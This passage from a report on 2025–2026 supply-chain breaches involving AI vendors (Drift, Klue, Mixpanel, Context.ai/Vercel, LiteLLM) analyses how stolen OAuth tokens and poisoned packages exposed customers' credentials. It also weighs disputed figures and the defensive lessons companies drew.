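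The copying took 3 minutes and 22 seconds, so even an administrator who noticed the export as it began would have had very little time to stop it. Administrators had a better chance of catching the earlier visits, because these were spread over five days and came from an address that did not belong to Drift. Clari/Salesloft later told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, and that they should treat successful connections from any other address as suspect.

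The attacker had taken text but no attachments. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text with tools it had written to detect its own credentials, and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It replaced all of them and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. The count does not include any passwords or keys for other companies' services that were in the text. Cloudflare told customers to replace any credentials they had ever sent to its support staff.

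Customers' tokens can end up in Salesforce through ordinary support requests. Suppose a developer at Ostrand cannot get a Cloudflare setting to work. She writes to support and pastes in the command she ran, which contains her API token. Cloudflare does not ask customers for keys, but the support form has a free text box, and the command is the quickest way to explain the problem. Support solves it the same day, but the message stays in Salesforce with a working token in it, and Ostrand has no reason to think about it again. Months later, someone steals the token through a chatbot vendor that Ostrand has no contract with.

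This kind of leak is harder to prevent than the leak of a badly stored password. A company can encrypt or restrict a database field meant for passwords, but a support message can contain anything, and staff need to read it. The leak was worse because Drift could export the full text of every support case, which a chatbot that records sales leads has no obvious need to do. After the breach, Cloudflare advised companies to give outside apps only the access they need and never to connect them through an administrator's account.

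Affected companies and their customers were also slow to learn of the theft. Salesloft posted a public notice when it revoked the tokens on 20 August, but Cloudflare had no sign that the notice concerned it until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. By 29 August, Cloudflare had replaced the tokens it found, but it did not notify its own customers until 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Until then, a customer whose token was in the stolen text could have acted only by chance.

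### How far AI mattered

The stolen tokens belonged to Drift, and much of the coverage treated the theft as an AI breach. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* put "third-party AI agent" in its headline. Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations* described Salesloft Drift as a platform with dozens of AI agents for tasks such as researching accounts and identifying buyers. But Clari/Salesloft lists agents with those jobs under the main Salesloft product, where Mandiant found only limited reconnaissance.

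The AI label is still partly apt. A chatbot that only answered questions could work without access to a customer database. Drift could also act on a conversation, which made it more useful to a sales team but required lasting access to Salesforce, and sometimes to email or the workplace chat service Slack. If demand for such tools leads more companies to connect them, each successful vendor will hold more tokens.

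However, no known step of the attack depended on AI. The attacker went through a code account, a cloud account and a set of OAuth tokens, then ran ordinary database queries, without using prompt injection on the chatbot or extracting data from a model. A plain contact form with the same access to Salesforce would have been just as useful to the attacker. Chat windows that fed sales databases existed before generative AI, so some of Drift's customers would probably have connected a similar tool even without generative AI.

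The sceptical reading of the method seems clearly right. AI's effect on the scale of the breach is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have counted how many of the 700 organisations connected Drift for its AI features.

### Klue and the 195 customers

Attackers used a similar method in June 2026 against Klue, a Canadian company whose software gives salespeople information about competitors. In its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026), FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine platforms that customers could connect to the Klue product involved, including Salesforce, Zoom, Slack and Google Drive.

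Klue's fullest account is its *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), which its chief executive published after the security company CrowdStrike finished investigating. On 11 June an attacker used a GitHub personal access token to insert code into the service that links Klue to other platforms. The code collected customers' OAuth tokens. Salesforce warned Klue of suspicious activity on 12 June, and the same morning Klue disabled the GitHub token and replaced the OAuth credentials. The GitHub token had been compromised earlier, but CrowdStrike could not establish how the attacker obtained it.

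Datadog Security Labs gives a slightly different timeline, in which Klue cut off Salesforce access on 12 June and revoked all customers' OAuth credentials on 13 June. By either account, Klue took a day or two to respond, compared with 12 days between the first known theft and the revocation at Drift. This was still too slow to prevent bulk exports. Salesforce also disabled the app on 17 June, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026).

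A group calling itself Icarus carried out the attack on Klue and demanded money. A second group then announced that it had taken the data from Icarus. This second group, not Klue, claimed that there were 195 victims, according to The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it*, which cites TechCrunch. The security company Huntress (2026), itself a victim, mentions a list of nearly 200 names and calls the group's claims unverified. SecurityWeek's *More Klue Breach Victims Identified as Hackers Get Hacked* also treats the figure of 195 as an allegation, and found that roughly two dozen companies had confirmed a compromise.

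Klue had not said how many clients the breach affected when Scott (2026) covered it on 24 June in *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*, and Klue's final account gives no number. Klue has hundreds of customers, so 195 victims is possible. But extortionists gain from a long list of victims, and the only firm figure is the two dozen or so confirmed cases. The figure of 195 also refers to companies, not tokens, and one company could have connected several platforms.

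The thieves who breached Klue seem to have wanted ransom more than credentials. On 16 June, Huntress staff received an email titled "top secret email" that gave them 48 hours to make contact. A second message followed 38 minutes later because the first contained the wrong contact code. The stolen Huntress data consisted of business contacts, price quotes and sales notes, and Huntress found no passwords in it. The password manager company LastPass lost customer data in the same way, according to The Next Web's *LastPass says hackers stole customer data through a supply chain breach* (2026).

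Klue told customers that Icarus had promised to delete the data. It also said Icarus believed the second group held only samples and had asked that nobody pay its rivals. These claims are hard to check, so customers had to rely on the word of the group that stole their data.

### Credentials that outlive their projects

Several accounts describe the credential used in the Klue breach as dormant. Klue's earlier statements largely support this description, though its final account does not use it. Scott quotes the first public statement, in which Klue blamed "a compromised legacy credential associated with an integration service". CRN's *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* reports the same explanation. According to The Next Web, Klue later disclosed that the credential dated from a limited pilot in 2022 and that nobody had revoked it when the company abandoned the project.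 Huntress calls it "long-disused but still active".

The final account mentions only a GitHub personal access token and does not give its age. The token is probably the same credential, although Klue does not say so. Klue also has not said who held it or why it still worked four years later.

An abandoned integration is a particular problem because nobody has a reason to look at it. When a company drops a pilot, the people involved move on to other work, but the credential keeps its access. If a thief starts using it, employees are unlikely to notice. Klue could have revoked the credential with almost no loss of service, but someone had to remember that it existed.

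Customers accumulate unused connections too. One of the stolen Huntress files had the name of Stripe, a payments company. It looked alarming but contained little more than dates, because Huntress had installed a Stripe integration in Salesforce and never used it. The leak could have been worse if Huntress had tried the integration with real payments for a month and then forgotten about it.

The account manager at Ostrand might stop using the meeting assistant after a trial. Closing the browser tab does not cancel the vendor's refresh token, and ending the subscription may not either. Google expires tokens that go unused for six months, but the vendor's server may keep this one in use by checking her calendar every few minutes. To be sure the token is cancelled, she or an administrator has to remove the app's access in her Google account.

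After the breach, Klue blocked personal access tokens across its GitHub organisation and moved to credentials that expire automatically. Salesloft had also stopped using personal access tokens after the Drift breach. Automatic expiry is useful for forgotten projects because credentials stop working unless someone renews them.

### Mixpanel and OpenAI's customer data

Mixpanel, OpenAI's analytics supplier, held OpenAI's data on its own systems, so the attacker who breached Mixpanel in November 2025 did not need tokens to reach that data. CPO Magazine reports that Mixpanel traced the breach to a campaign of fraudulent text messages that began around 8 November.

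Mixpanel learned on 9 November that an attacker had exported a dataset, and it shared the affected data with OpenAI on 25 November, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach*. The dataset included the names and email addresses on API accounts and the users' approximate locations. It contained no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

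The same article reported that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users. OpenAI qualified this on 19 December, when it updated its *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI said it had notified them along with everyone else in November and had changed only the public description.

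AI had even less to do with the Mixpanel breach than with the Drift breach. Mixpanel sold ordinary analytics, the attacker used ordinary phishing, and the main link to AI was that the customer was OpenAI. But the remedy was weaker. Revoking Drift's tokens stopped the attacker from reading more customer records. OpenAI stopped sending new data to Mixpanel, but it couldn't recall the names and addresses that had already been copied. These can be used for further phishing, since a fake notice about an unpaid OpenAI bill is more convincing to people who have a developer account.

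## The Vercel breach: an AI tool connected by one employee

In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and apps for software developers, disclosed a breach that began at an AI company. Drift's and Klue's customers had chosen those suppliers, but Vercel was not a customer of the AI company. One Vercel employee had signed up for its product with a work account, and an attacker used that connection to reach Vercel's systems and read its customers' credentials.

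The product was AI Office Suite, from a small company, Context.ai. Its AI agents worked on presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could also take actions in a user's other applications. Context.ai launched the product in June 2025 for individuals, who could sign up without involving their employer.

### From a game cheat to customers' credentials

The public account of the attack comes from Context.ai, Vercel and Hudson Rock, a company that collects and sells data about infostealer infections:

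1. In February 2026 a Context.ai employee downloaded cheats for the online game Roblox and infected a computer with Lumma Stealer, according to Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). The malware copied credentials for Google Workspace (Google's email and document service for companies) and for several developer services.
2. In March an intruder entered Context.ai's AWS environment. Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) says the company detected and stopped this.
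3. During that intrusion the attacker "likely" took OAuth tokens belonging to some Office Suite users, Context.ai says.
4. The attacker used one of these tokens to get into a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Both companies give this account, though Context.ai says only that it "appears" to have happened.
5. From the Google account the attacker reached the employee's Vercel account and then Vercel's internal systems, according to Vercel.
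6. There the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, also according to Vercel.

The infection is the least certain part of the account. Hudson Rock thinks it very probably led to the March intrusion, because its database contains only one infostealer infection at Context.ai and the timing fits. This circumstantial evidence is decent, but an attacker could have used phishing or another method that wouldn't appear in such a database. Hackread's *Vercel Breach Linked to Context.ai, ShinyHunters Says It’s Not Involved* (2026) reports that Context.ai did not confirm the malware story, and Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) also treats it as unconfirmed.

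Hudson Rock also found Vercel administration pages in the infected computer's browser history. The pages belong to a team called "context-inc", so they were probably the settings for Context.ai's own projects, which it seems to have hosted with Vercel. A customer's login would not normally give access to Vercel's internal systems, and both companies trace the attack through the Google token instead.

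Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into the company's systems. A Google token alone does not log someone in to those systems. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) suggests that the attacker may have found credentials in the employee's email or files, used the Google login to enter other services, or gone through another connected tool.

The number of affected customers is unknown too. Vercel first said a "limited subset" was affected, then checked more logs and found a small number of additional accounts. Choda (2026), in *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026*, found no published count as of 29 September, and Vercel closed the incident on 16 October without giving one.

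### The mistaken June 2024 date

The first version of Trend Micro's analysis, published on 20 April, gave a very different timeline. Trend Micro dated the start of the attack to around June 2024 and concluded that the attacker had gone unnoticed for about 22 months. It marked that start date as confirmed by Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch.

A day later Trend Micro changed its estimate of when the attack began from 2024 to February 2026, which meant it had lasted about two months. It also withdrew its claim that the whole platform had been exposed, explaining that the attacker had needed separate access to each customer team. The 2024 date was very unlikely to be right for a token from AI Office Suite, which did not exist until a year later.

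The corrected figure of two months is roughly the time between the reported infection at Context.ai and Vercel's disclosure. Nobody has published the dates on which the attacker entered or left Vercel, so the figure doesn't establish how long the attacker had access. Trend Micro also marks the infection as confirmed, citing a Context.ai statement that doesn't mention malware.

### The $2 million offer

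SecurityWeek's *Next.js Creator Vercel Hacked* reports that on 19 April, the day Vercel disclosed the breach, someone using the name of a well-known criminal group, ShinyHunters, offered Vercel's data for $2 million on the criminal marketplace BreachForums. The seller claimed to have access keys, source code and databases. Computing's *Vercel breach linked to third-party tool as hackers claim data theft* reports that a sample shared online contained details of 580 employee accounts, but that nobody had verified it.

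ShinyHunters denied involvement. In a statement quoted by Hackread, the group said it no longer ran BreachForums and called the people using its name "fake, impersonators, and scammers". A criminal group's denial is weak evidence by itself, but Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group also thought the seller was "likely an imposter". CyberScoop's *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* quotes Larsen's warning that the exposed data posed a real risk regardless of who had taken it.

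The $2 million may have been a sale price, a ransom or both. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* describes a ransom demand, and Computing reports that the seller claimed to have discussed one with Vercel. Hackread found no confirmed demand made directly to Vercel. The listing had disappeared by the time Hackread published its report.

The seller also raised the possibility of a supply-chain attack through Vercel's free software. Vercel maintains Next.js, a toolkit for building websites. Developers download it more than 9 million times a week, according to CyberScoop's *Vercel attack fallout expands to more customers and third-party systems*. An altered version could therefore have spread to a very large number of companies. Vercel checked its packages with GitHub, Microsoft, the security company Socket and npm, the service that distributes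 them, and reported no sign of tampering.

### A personal sign-up with "Allow All" permissions

According to Context.ai, the Vercel employee granted its app "Allow All" permissions. Neither company has published the exact scopes. Even an employee who isn't an administrator can expose a lot of company data with one such grant if they have access to many internal tools (Push Security, 2026). Office Suite's agents were meant to act across a user's applications, so an employee who wanted to try them had a reason to accept all the permissions.

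If Vercel had bought the product, its security staff might have asked why it needed so much access, but the employee signed up without involving them. Security specialists use the term "shadow AI" for AI tools that employees use for work without the company's approval. Push Security thinks the employee probably tried the product and forgot about it, though neither Vercel nor Context.ai has said so.

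Each company put some of the blame on the other. Vercel traced the incident to Context.ai's compromise, while Context.ai said that Vercel's settings appeared to have let an employee grant such broad permissions. Both points seem fair. The attacker needed a token that Context.ai had failed to protect, and the token was useful because Vercel had not required an administrator to approve the app. Vercel's settings were common. Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security told Pages for *AI Autopsy* (2026) that most companies' Google and Microsoft accounts still let any employee connect outside apps.

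A review of Context.ai's paperwork might not have helped much. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* reports that Delve had performed Context.ai's security certifications. An anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of faking customer data and using auditors who approved everything, which Delve denies. A reviewer who asked only for a certificate would presumably have received one, so the tool's permissions would have been a better reason to refuse it.

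### Encrypted variables that the attacker could still read

Once the attacker was inside Vercel, the damage to each affected customer depended on a setting that the customer controlled.

Vercel encrypts all environment variables in storage, so the several accounts that describe the stolen variables as unencrypted are misleading. These include Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* and the TechCrunch article *App host Vercel says it was hacked and customer data stolen*. The encryption protects the variables from someone who copies the disk, but not from someone who can request them through Vercel's systems, which decrypt the values before returning them.

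Customers could prevent this by marking a variable as "sensitive". Vercel's announcement of the feature, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, says that sensitive values "can only be decrypted during builds", when Vercel assembles the customer's app. Afterwards nobody could look them up in the settings. Vercel said in a statement quoted by The Record that it had no evidence that the attacker had read any sensitive values.

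The protection was off by default, so a "non-sensitive" variable was one that nobody had marked as sensitive. Suppose Ostrand hosts its booking site with Vercel and stores three variables there: the site's public address, the password to its database and its key for the inference provider. A developer adds all three without turning the protection on. The address is harmless, but an attacker who reached Vercel through Context.ai, a company Ostrand may never have heard of, could use the other two to copy clinics' appointments and run AI models at Ostrand's expense.

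Trend Micro estimates that a typical project holds 10 to 30 variables, so a company with 50 projects would have 500 to 1,500. It argues that few developers will protect their secrets if they have to mark each one by hand. Vercel has not said how many customers used the protection, but the argument is persuasive because an app works just as well with the setting off, and the developer gets no reminder to turn it on.

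An older version of Vercel's documentation, *Sensitive Environment Variables*, describes a team-wide policy that an account owner could switch on to protect newly created variables. But the policy was optional too, and someone at the company had to know about it. The protection was also unavailable for variables used in development, when programmers test an app before release, so a developer who wanted one setting for every stage had a practical reason to leave a key unprotected.

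### What Vercel changed

Vercel quickly added a page where customers could review all of a team's variables and made the protection easier to find. When Trend Micro updated its analysis on 21 April, developers using the dashboard still had to switch the protection on themselves. Around the same time, Vercel updated its command-line tool to protect new variables by default in an app's live and preview versions, though developers could opt out.

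In July, Vercel began hiding sensitive values of 32 characters or more in build logs (Healey, 2026, *Build logs now redact Sensitive Environment Variable values*). These logs record each step of building an app, and a badly written program can accidentally print a key in them.

Vercel later removed the "sensitive" setting. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* explains that developers now choose one of two types for each variable. Authorised team members can still read a Config value after saving it. They can replace a Secret but cannot view it again. Secrets also work in development, according to Vercel's current documentation, *Config and Secret environment variables*.

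The new choice is probably an improvement on a setting that developers could overlook, and "Secret" is a clearer name for a password than "sensitive". However, Vercel retired the policy that let an owner force protection on every new variable, so a hurried developer can still save a password as Config. To turn variables that a connected service created into Secrets, the customer has to disconnect the service, replace its credentials and reconnect it with the protection on.

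These changes would limit what customers lose if someone breaks into Vercel's systems again. Vercel has published less about how it would prevent another break-in. Hackread reports tighter controls on access to internal systems, but the improvements in Vercel's bulletin do not cover the apps its employees can connect to their work accounts.

Vercel warned customers that deleting a project, or even a whole account, would not make its stolen secrets safe. A copied database password works until someone changes it at the database, so Vercel told customers to replace their credentials before deleting anything.

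### The delay at Context.ai

After detecting the March intrusion, Context.ai hired CrowdStrike to investigate and informed one customer it had identified as affected. It also closed the AWS environment and shut down the consumer product. The theft of users' tokens became public only when Context.ai published a statement on 19 April. The company has not said on which day in March it found the intruder, so the delay between detection and disclosure was between 19 and 49 days.

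Context.ai says it did not know about the tokens in March. It says it learned of the theft from information from Vercel and its own further investigation, then immediately worked to inform all affected customers. In the statement dated 19 April, the company wrote that it learned this "today", but The Record quotes a version with "recently", so the date is less certain. Context.ai has since removed the statement from its website, according to Choda.

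The explanation may well be true, since investigators do not always find out what an intruder copied. But Context.ai knew that someone had entered the environment behind a product that connected to its users' other accounts. Vercel says hundreds of users across many organisations may have been affected. Context.ai could have assumed that the attacker had every token, as Google advised Drift's customers to do, and warned all of these users in March. Revoking tokens usually breaks connections people rely on, but Context.ai was closing the product anyway, so revoking them would have caused its users almost no disruption.

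Closing the AWS environment did not by itself disable the stolen tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them. Context.ai does not mention revoking any tokens in March. Klayman (2026) writes in *The Vercel and Context AI breach* that the company also shut down the product's OAuth application, which Context.ai's statement does not specify. If it did so in March, the attacker had probably already used the Vercel token, and a warning might have come too late to prevent the first entry. A warning would still have given Vercel a reason to examine that employee's account weeks earlier.

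More than a month before publishing its post, Hudson Rock obtained the credentials stolen from the infected computer. It argues that revoking them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. Hudson Rock sells monitoring for stolen credentials, and its argument holds only if the attackers got in through that infection. It does not mention having warned Context.ai at the time.

Vercel has not said publicly when it first noticed the intrusion. One customer, Andrey Zagoruiko, reported that OpenAI had warned of a leaked API key on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, and that the key had existed only in Vercel.

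Trend Micro rightly notes that this single report does not prove that Vercel knew about the breach on 10 April. OpenAI usually sends such warnings when it finds a key in a public place, such as GitHub, and a thief would have little reason to post a working key there. The key could also have leaked in an unrelated way. Vercel later found signs of compromise in other customer accounts, but the compromises did not seem to have started on its systems. TechRadar's *Vercel identifies more accounts 'with evidence of prior compromise' exposed during security* reports that the company attributed them to malware or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

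### Did AI speed up the attacker?

Rauch wrote on X that he believed the attackers were "highly sophisticated and, I strongly suspect, significantly accelerated by AI". His reasons were their speed and their detailed knowledge of Vercel. In its bulletin, Vercel calls the attacker sophisticated for the same two reasons but leaves out the suspicion about AI.

Speed is weak evidence that an attacker used AI. An ordinary script can very quickly list the projects that an account can open and request the variables in each. The attacker who used Drift's access copied Cloudflare's support cases in under four minutes, and no known step of that attack depended on AI.

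The attacker's knowledge of Vercel is harder to explain, but they could have gained it without AI by attacking other Vercel accounts first. After Vercel and its partners had analysed nearly a petabyte of logs, Rauch wrote that the attacker had been active beyond Context.ai. Intelligence pointed to malware that searched computers for valuable credentials, including keys to Vercel accounts. According to CyberScoop, he also said the logs repeatedly showed "rapid and comprehensive API usage" aimed at non-sensitive variables after keys were stolen.

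Trend Micro suggests that stronger evidence might include, for example, logs showing an attacker using Vercel's own terms correctly without having explored its systems first, or changing approach fluently after each error. Vercel may have such evidence, but it has not published any. Rauch's suspicion is plausible because, as Trend Micro notes, Microsoft had documented that same month that criminals were using generative AI to write code and automate attacks. But an experienced attacker with a good script could equally have done what Vercel has disclosed so far.

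## LiteLLM: malicious code in software that holds AI keys

LiteLLM is a free program that connects other software to AI models and stores AI keys. This makes it a more specialised target than Vercel, whose stolen environment variables could hold any kind of credential. In March 2026 attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from the computers where people installed them. Another attacker did much the same in October.

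### What an AI gateway does

Suppose Ostrand adds a second inference provider in case the first fails, and then a third that is cheaper for short messages. Each has its own request format, key and bill. An AI gateway is a program that sits between a company's software and its inference providers. With a gateway, Ostrand's software sends every request in one format. The gateway chooses a provider, attaches that provider's key, forwards the request and returns the answer. It can also log requests and enforce a budget for each team.

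LiteLLM works with more than 100 models. Developers can build it into a program or run it as a server that the whole company shares. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum, explains that the server collects the keys for providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic in one database. Anyone who breaks into the server can therefore get the keys to every account it uses.

The gateway also helps with security because Ostrand knows where its three keys are and can replace them in one place. Otherwise, it might copy them into several programs and lose track of them. But Ostrand has to protect the gateway much better than it would have to protect any one of those programs.

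A gateway can also leak the credentials that pass through it. LiteLLM (2026) describes an unrelated bug, dated 18 March, that could write callers' API keys to the gateway's logs in readable form when a customer used a certain kind of custom safety filter.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March supply-chain attack had two stages, and its first victim was Trivy, a free scanner that checks software for known weaknesses. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that an attacker abused an automated job in Trivy's GitHub account. Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, then replaced its credentials but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious version of the scanner, according to The Hacker News (2026).

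LiteLLM ran Trivy on its own code in its automated build process. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), the company's chief executive and technology chief, name three weaknesses in that process. It didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, so it installed the poisoned one. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The scanner could read these credentials, although it needed none of them.

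On 24 March the attackers published LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 on PyPI, the public index from which developers install Python software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers seem to have uploaded the files directly, bypassing the normal release process. The source code on GitHub did not contain the malicious code, so a developer who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong.

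The security company CloudSEK (2026) instead reports that LiteLLM's poisoned build process produced and published the two versions. When The Hacker News asked about the discrepancy, CloudSEK replied that the two accounts covered different stages of one attack. This only partly reconciles them, because the files either went through the build process or bypassed it. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) supports LiteLLM's account, stating that a publishing token leaked through Trivy and the malicious releases followed.

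### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, and many later accounts repeat this. PyPI says they were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes. It also says 1 hour and 19 minutes passed before anyone reported a problem, so a 40-minute window would have closed before the first report.

PyPI's longer window is probably right. PyPI controlled the downloads and counted more than 119,000 of them for the malicious versions. LiteLLM is normally installed about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions, so a forty-minute window would allow only 68,000 installations, even if every one fetched malicious code. Over PyPI's window, 119,000 is a little under half the usual number of installations, which fits PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations take the newest version.

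The 119,000 downloads aren't a count of victims. An automated build system may install the same package many times a day, and some downloads probably went to security researchers or to sites that copy PyPI's files.

Someone noticed the attack by luck. *Malicious Code Found in LiteLLM PyPI Release 1.82.8* (2026) says that a developer's installation failed with a memory fault, and that the code might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time. The research company FutureSearch sent the first of the 13 reports that PyPI received.

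The public discussion was less useful. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the owner's account closed the warning on GitHub as "not planned" while hundreds of bots filled it with junk. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the maintainer's accounts too. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, also left the boast "teampcp owns BerriAI" in the description of a GitHub repository. BerriAI develops LiteLLM.

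### What the malicious code collected

The code searched each computer for passwords, cloud keys, environment variables and other credentials, encrypted them and sent them to a server with a name resembling LiteLLM's. Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secrets. It also found that the code could spread through a company's cluster of servers and leave a back door. According to The Hacker News, Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, found that the code read environment variables holding OpenAI and Anthropic keys.

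In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran every time Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. A company could also be exposed without choosing LiteLLM, because other software can install it. Suppose an Ostrand developer tries a free toolkit for building AI agents on the morning of 24 March. The toolkit needs LiteLLM and automatically installs the newest version. Ostrand has no gateway, and nobody there has heard of LiteLLM. But the developer's laptop holds the key for the inference provider and the password to the clinics' database, and the attackers now have both.

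The attack did not affect companies that ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package containing the gateway and everything it needs. LiteLLM built that image from fixed versions of its components and did not use the PyPI releases. Many shared gateways, the servers with the most AI keys, may therefore have been safe in March. The attack did expose AI keys, but mostly because they were on the affected machines, as were cloud keys and database passwords.

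### The Mercor breach

The best-known victim was Mercor, a company valued at $10 billion that hires many contractors to produce training data for AI developers. Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

The Next Web (2026) reports a loss of about four terabytes, citing court filings and the hackers' claims. Most of this was video interviews and identity documents, and the rest included source code and a 211-gigabyte user database. The files may contain the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 contractors and customers. These sizes may be too high, because the hackers had a reason to exaggerate and the plaintiffs may have relied on their claims. The simplest way for the hackers to get that much data through the malicious package would have been to steal a cloud key, but this is an inference.

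Mercor's clients were also concerned about their training datasets, which AI developers keep secret because competitors could learn from them how a model was made. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) reports that Meta paused all work with Mercor indefinitely and that other labs were reconsidering theirs. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, while Anthropic declined to comment. Benzinga reports that OpenAI kept its projects going but was checking whether its datasets had leaked. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its users' data.

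By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some of the claims go well beyond the breach, including an allegation that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients. Mercor disputes the claims. A breach can make such monitoring much more harmful, since it can expose any screenshots the company has stored.

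### What the figure of 2,500 companies counts

In August 2026 CloudSEK said the attack may have exposed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines, the automated systems that assemble and test software. The first figure is the number of organisations that CloudSEK could connect to files the attackers had captured, not the number of LiteLLM installations, stolen keys or confirmed intrusions.

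CloudSEK told The Hacker News that it had obtained about 434,000 such files from confidential sources. To work out whose they were, it looked for clues such as the machine's name and the email domains of developers who had changed the code. It gave a match a "high" confidence rating only if the organisation's own web domain appeared. A name in a code repository's address was enough only for "medium", presumably because anyone can copy a company's public code. CloudSEK ran two separate checks and used the lower rating.

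CloudSEK's ratings measure how sure it is about who owns a file, and are a poor guide to how much the owner lost. Its published list attributes 3,459 secrets to X Corp and one to Bosch. Volkswagen has a high rating and 2,242 recorded runs, but no secrets.

The figure of 434,000 pipelines is less reliable. CloudSEK called them "pipelines" in its report, but told The Hacker News that the figure counts captured files and thefts of data, and that the company had not removed duplicates. One pipeline that ran a hundred times could have produced a hundred files. *Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Companies in Largest AI Infrastructure Breach* (Willing, 2026) nonetheless reports that the attack "affected" about 434,000 pipelines.

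Both figures also cover more than LiteLLM. CloudSEK's data comes from three poisoned tools: Trivy, LiteLLM and KICS, a scanner from the security company Checkmarx. CloudSEK does not say how many of the 2,500 organisations had LiteLLM.

CloudSEK warns that its figures don't prove that every company on the list was compromised or that every credential was stolen. This seems slightly too cautious for companies with secrets in the files. If the files are what the attackers collected and CloudSEK has identified the owner correctly, the attackers took those secrets. The dataset doesn't show whether anyone used them.

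A second security company, CybelAngel, examined 153 gigabytes of stolen data and connected it to more than 2,000 organisations. CybelAngel's *The LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the files came from running systems, so the credentials in them worked when the attackers copied them. These credentials included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's Gemini models. But CybelAngel probably studied much the same files as CloudSEK, so its findings only weakly confirm CloudSEK's. Both companies also sell monitoring for this kind of exposure.

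Far fewer intrusions have been confirmed. Apart from Mercor, The Hacker News names Checkmarx and the European Commission, neither of which was breached through LiteLLM. Attackers entered Checkmarx's code repositories with credentials obtained through Trivy. CERT-EU, the EU's security team, assessed with high confidence that the attackers had also reached one of the Commission's AWS accounts through Trivy and taken about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. The LiteLLM attack did serious damage at Mercor, but the evidence doesn't show that it breached 2,500 companies.

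### TeamPCP and the arrests in Australia

Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, reports that TeamPCP had put malicious code into hundreds of free software tools since late 2025 and extorted the victims. The group compromises a tool, steals credentials from the programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to compromise the tools they maintain. It compromised LiteLLM this way, using credentials stolen through Trivy.

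TeamPCP also recruited through a contest, offering $1,000 in cryptocurrency for the largest supply-chain attack using a self-spreading program whose code had appeared online. It scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they had compromised, which gave them a reason to choose popular ones. The security company Dataminr thought the real purpose was to find talent and buy access from the participants.

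In late August 2026, Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with 14 offences in total. Martin (2026), in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*, reports that police allege both were "principal participants" whom TeamPCP paid in cryptocurrency. Underhill (2026), in *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that the group stole more than 500,000 credentials in its attacks.

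The arrests may not end the attacks. Austin Larsen of Google's threat intelligence group told Krebs that TeamPCP was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" rather than a structured gang. Other members, and anyone who bought access from them, could carry on.

Arrests also do not cancel the stolen keys, which work for anyone until their owners revoke them or they expire. Police can seize a suspect's laptop, but they have no way of finding every copy of the data on it. CloudSEK and CybelAngel had both obtained stolen files before the arrests, which suggests that the files had already spread.

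The FBI had warned on 2 July that people connected to the group would probably use the credentials long after the original thefts. If Ostrand had not replaced its inference key, a thief could still use it in September or sell it for LLMjacking. Replacing only some credentials can leave a company open to attack, as happened with Trivy, where the attackers needed only the credentials that Aqua had missed.

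### The second malicious release

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build process, moved towards short-lived publishing credentials and began signing its Docker images so users could check where they came from. On 21 October 2026, that process built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM published a settings file containing the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. The company quickly removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the exposed keys, but it never revoked this one.

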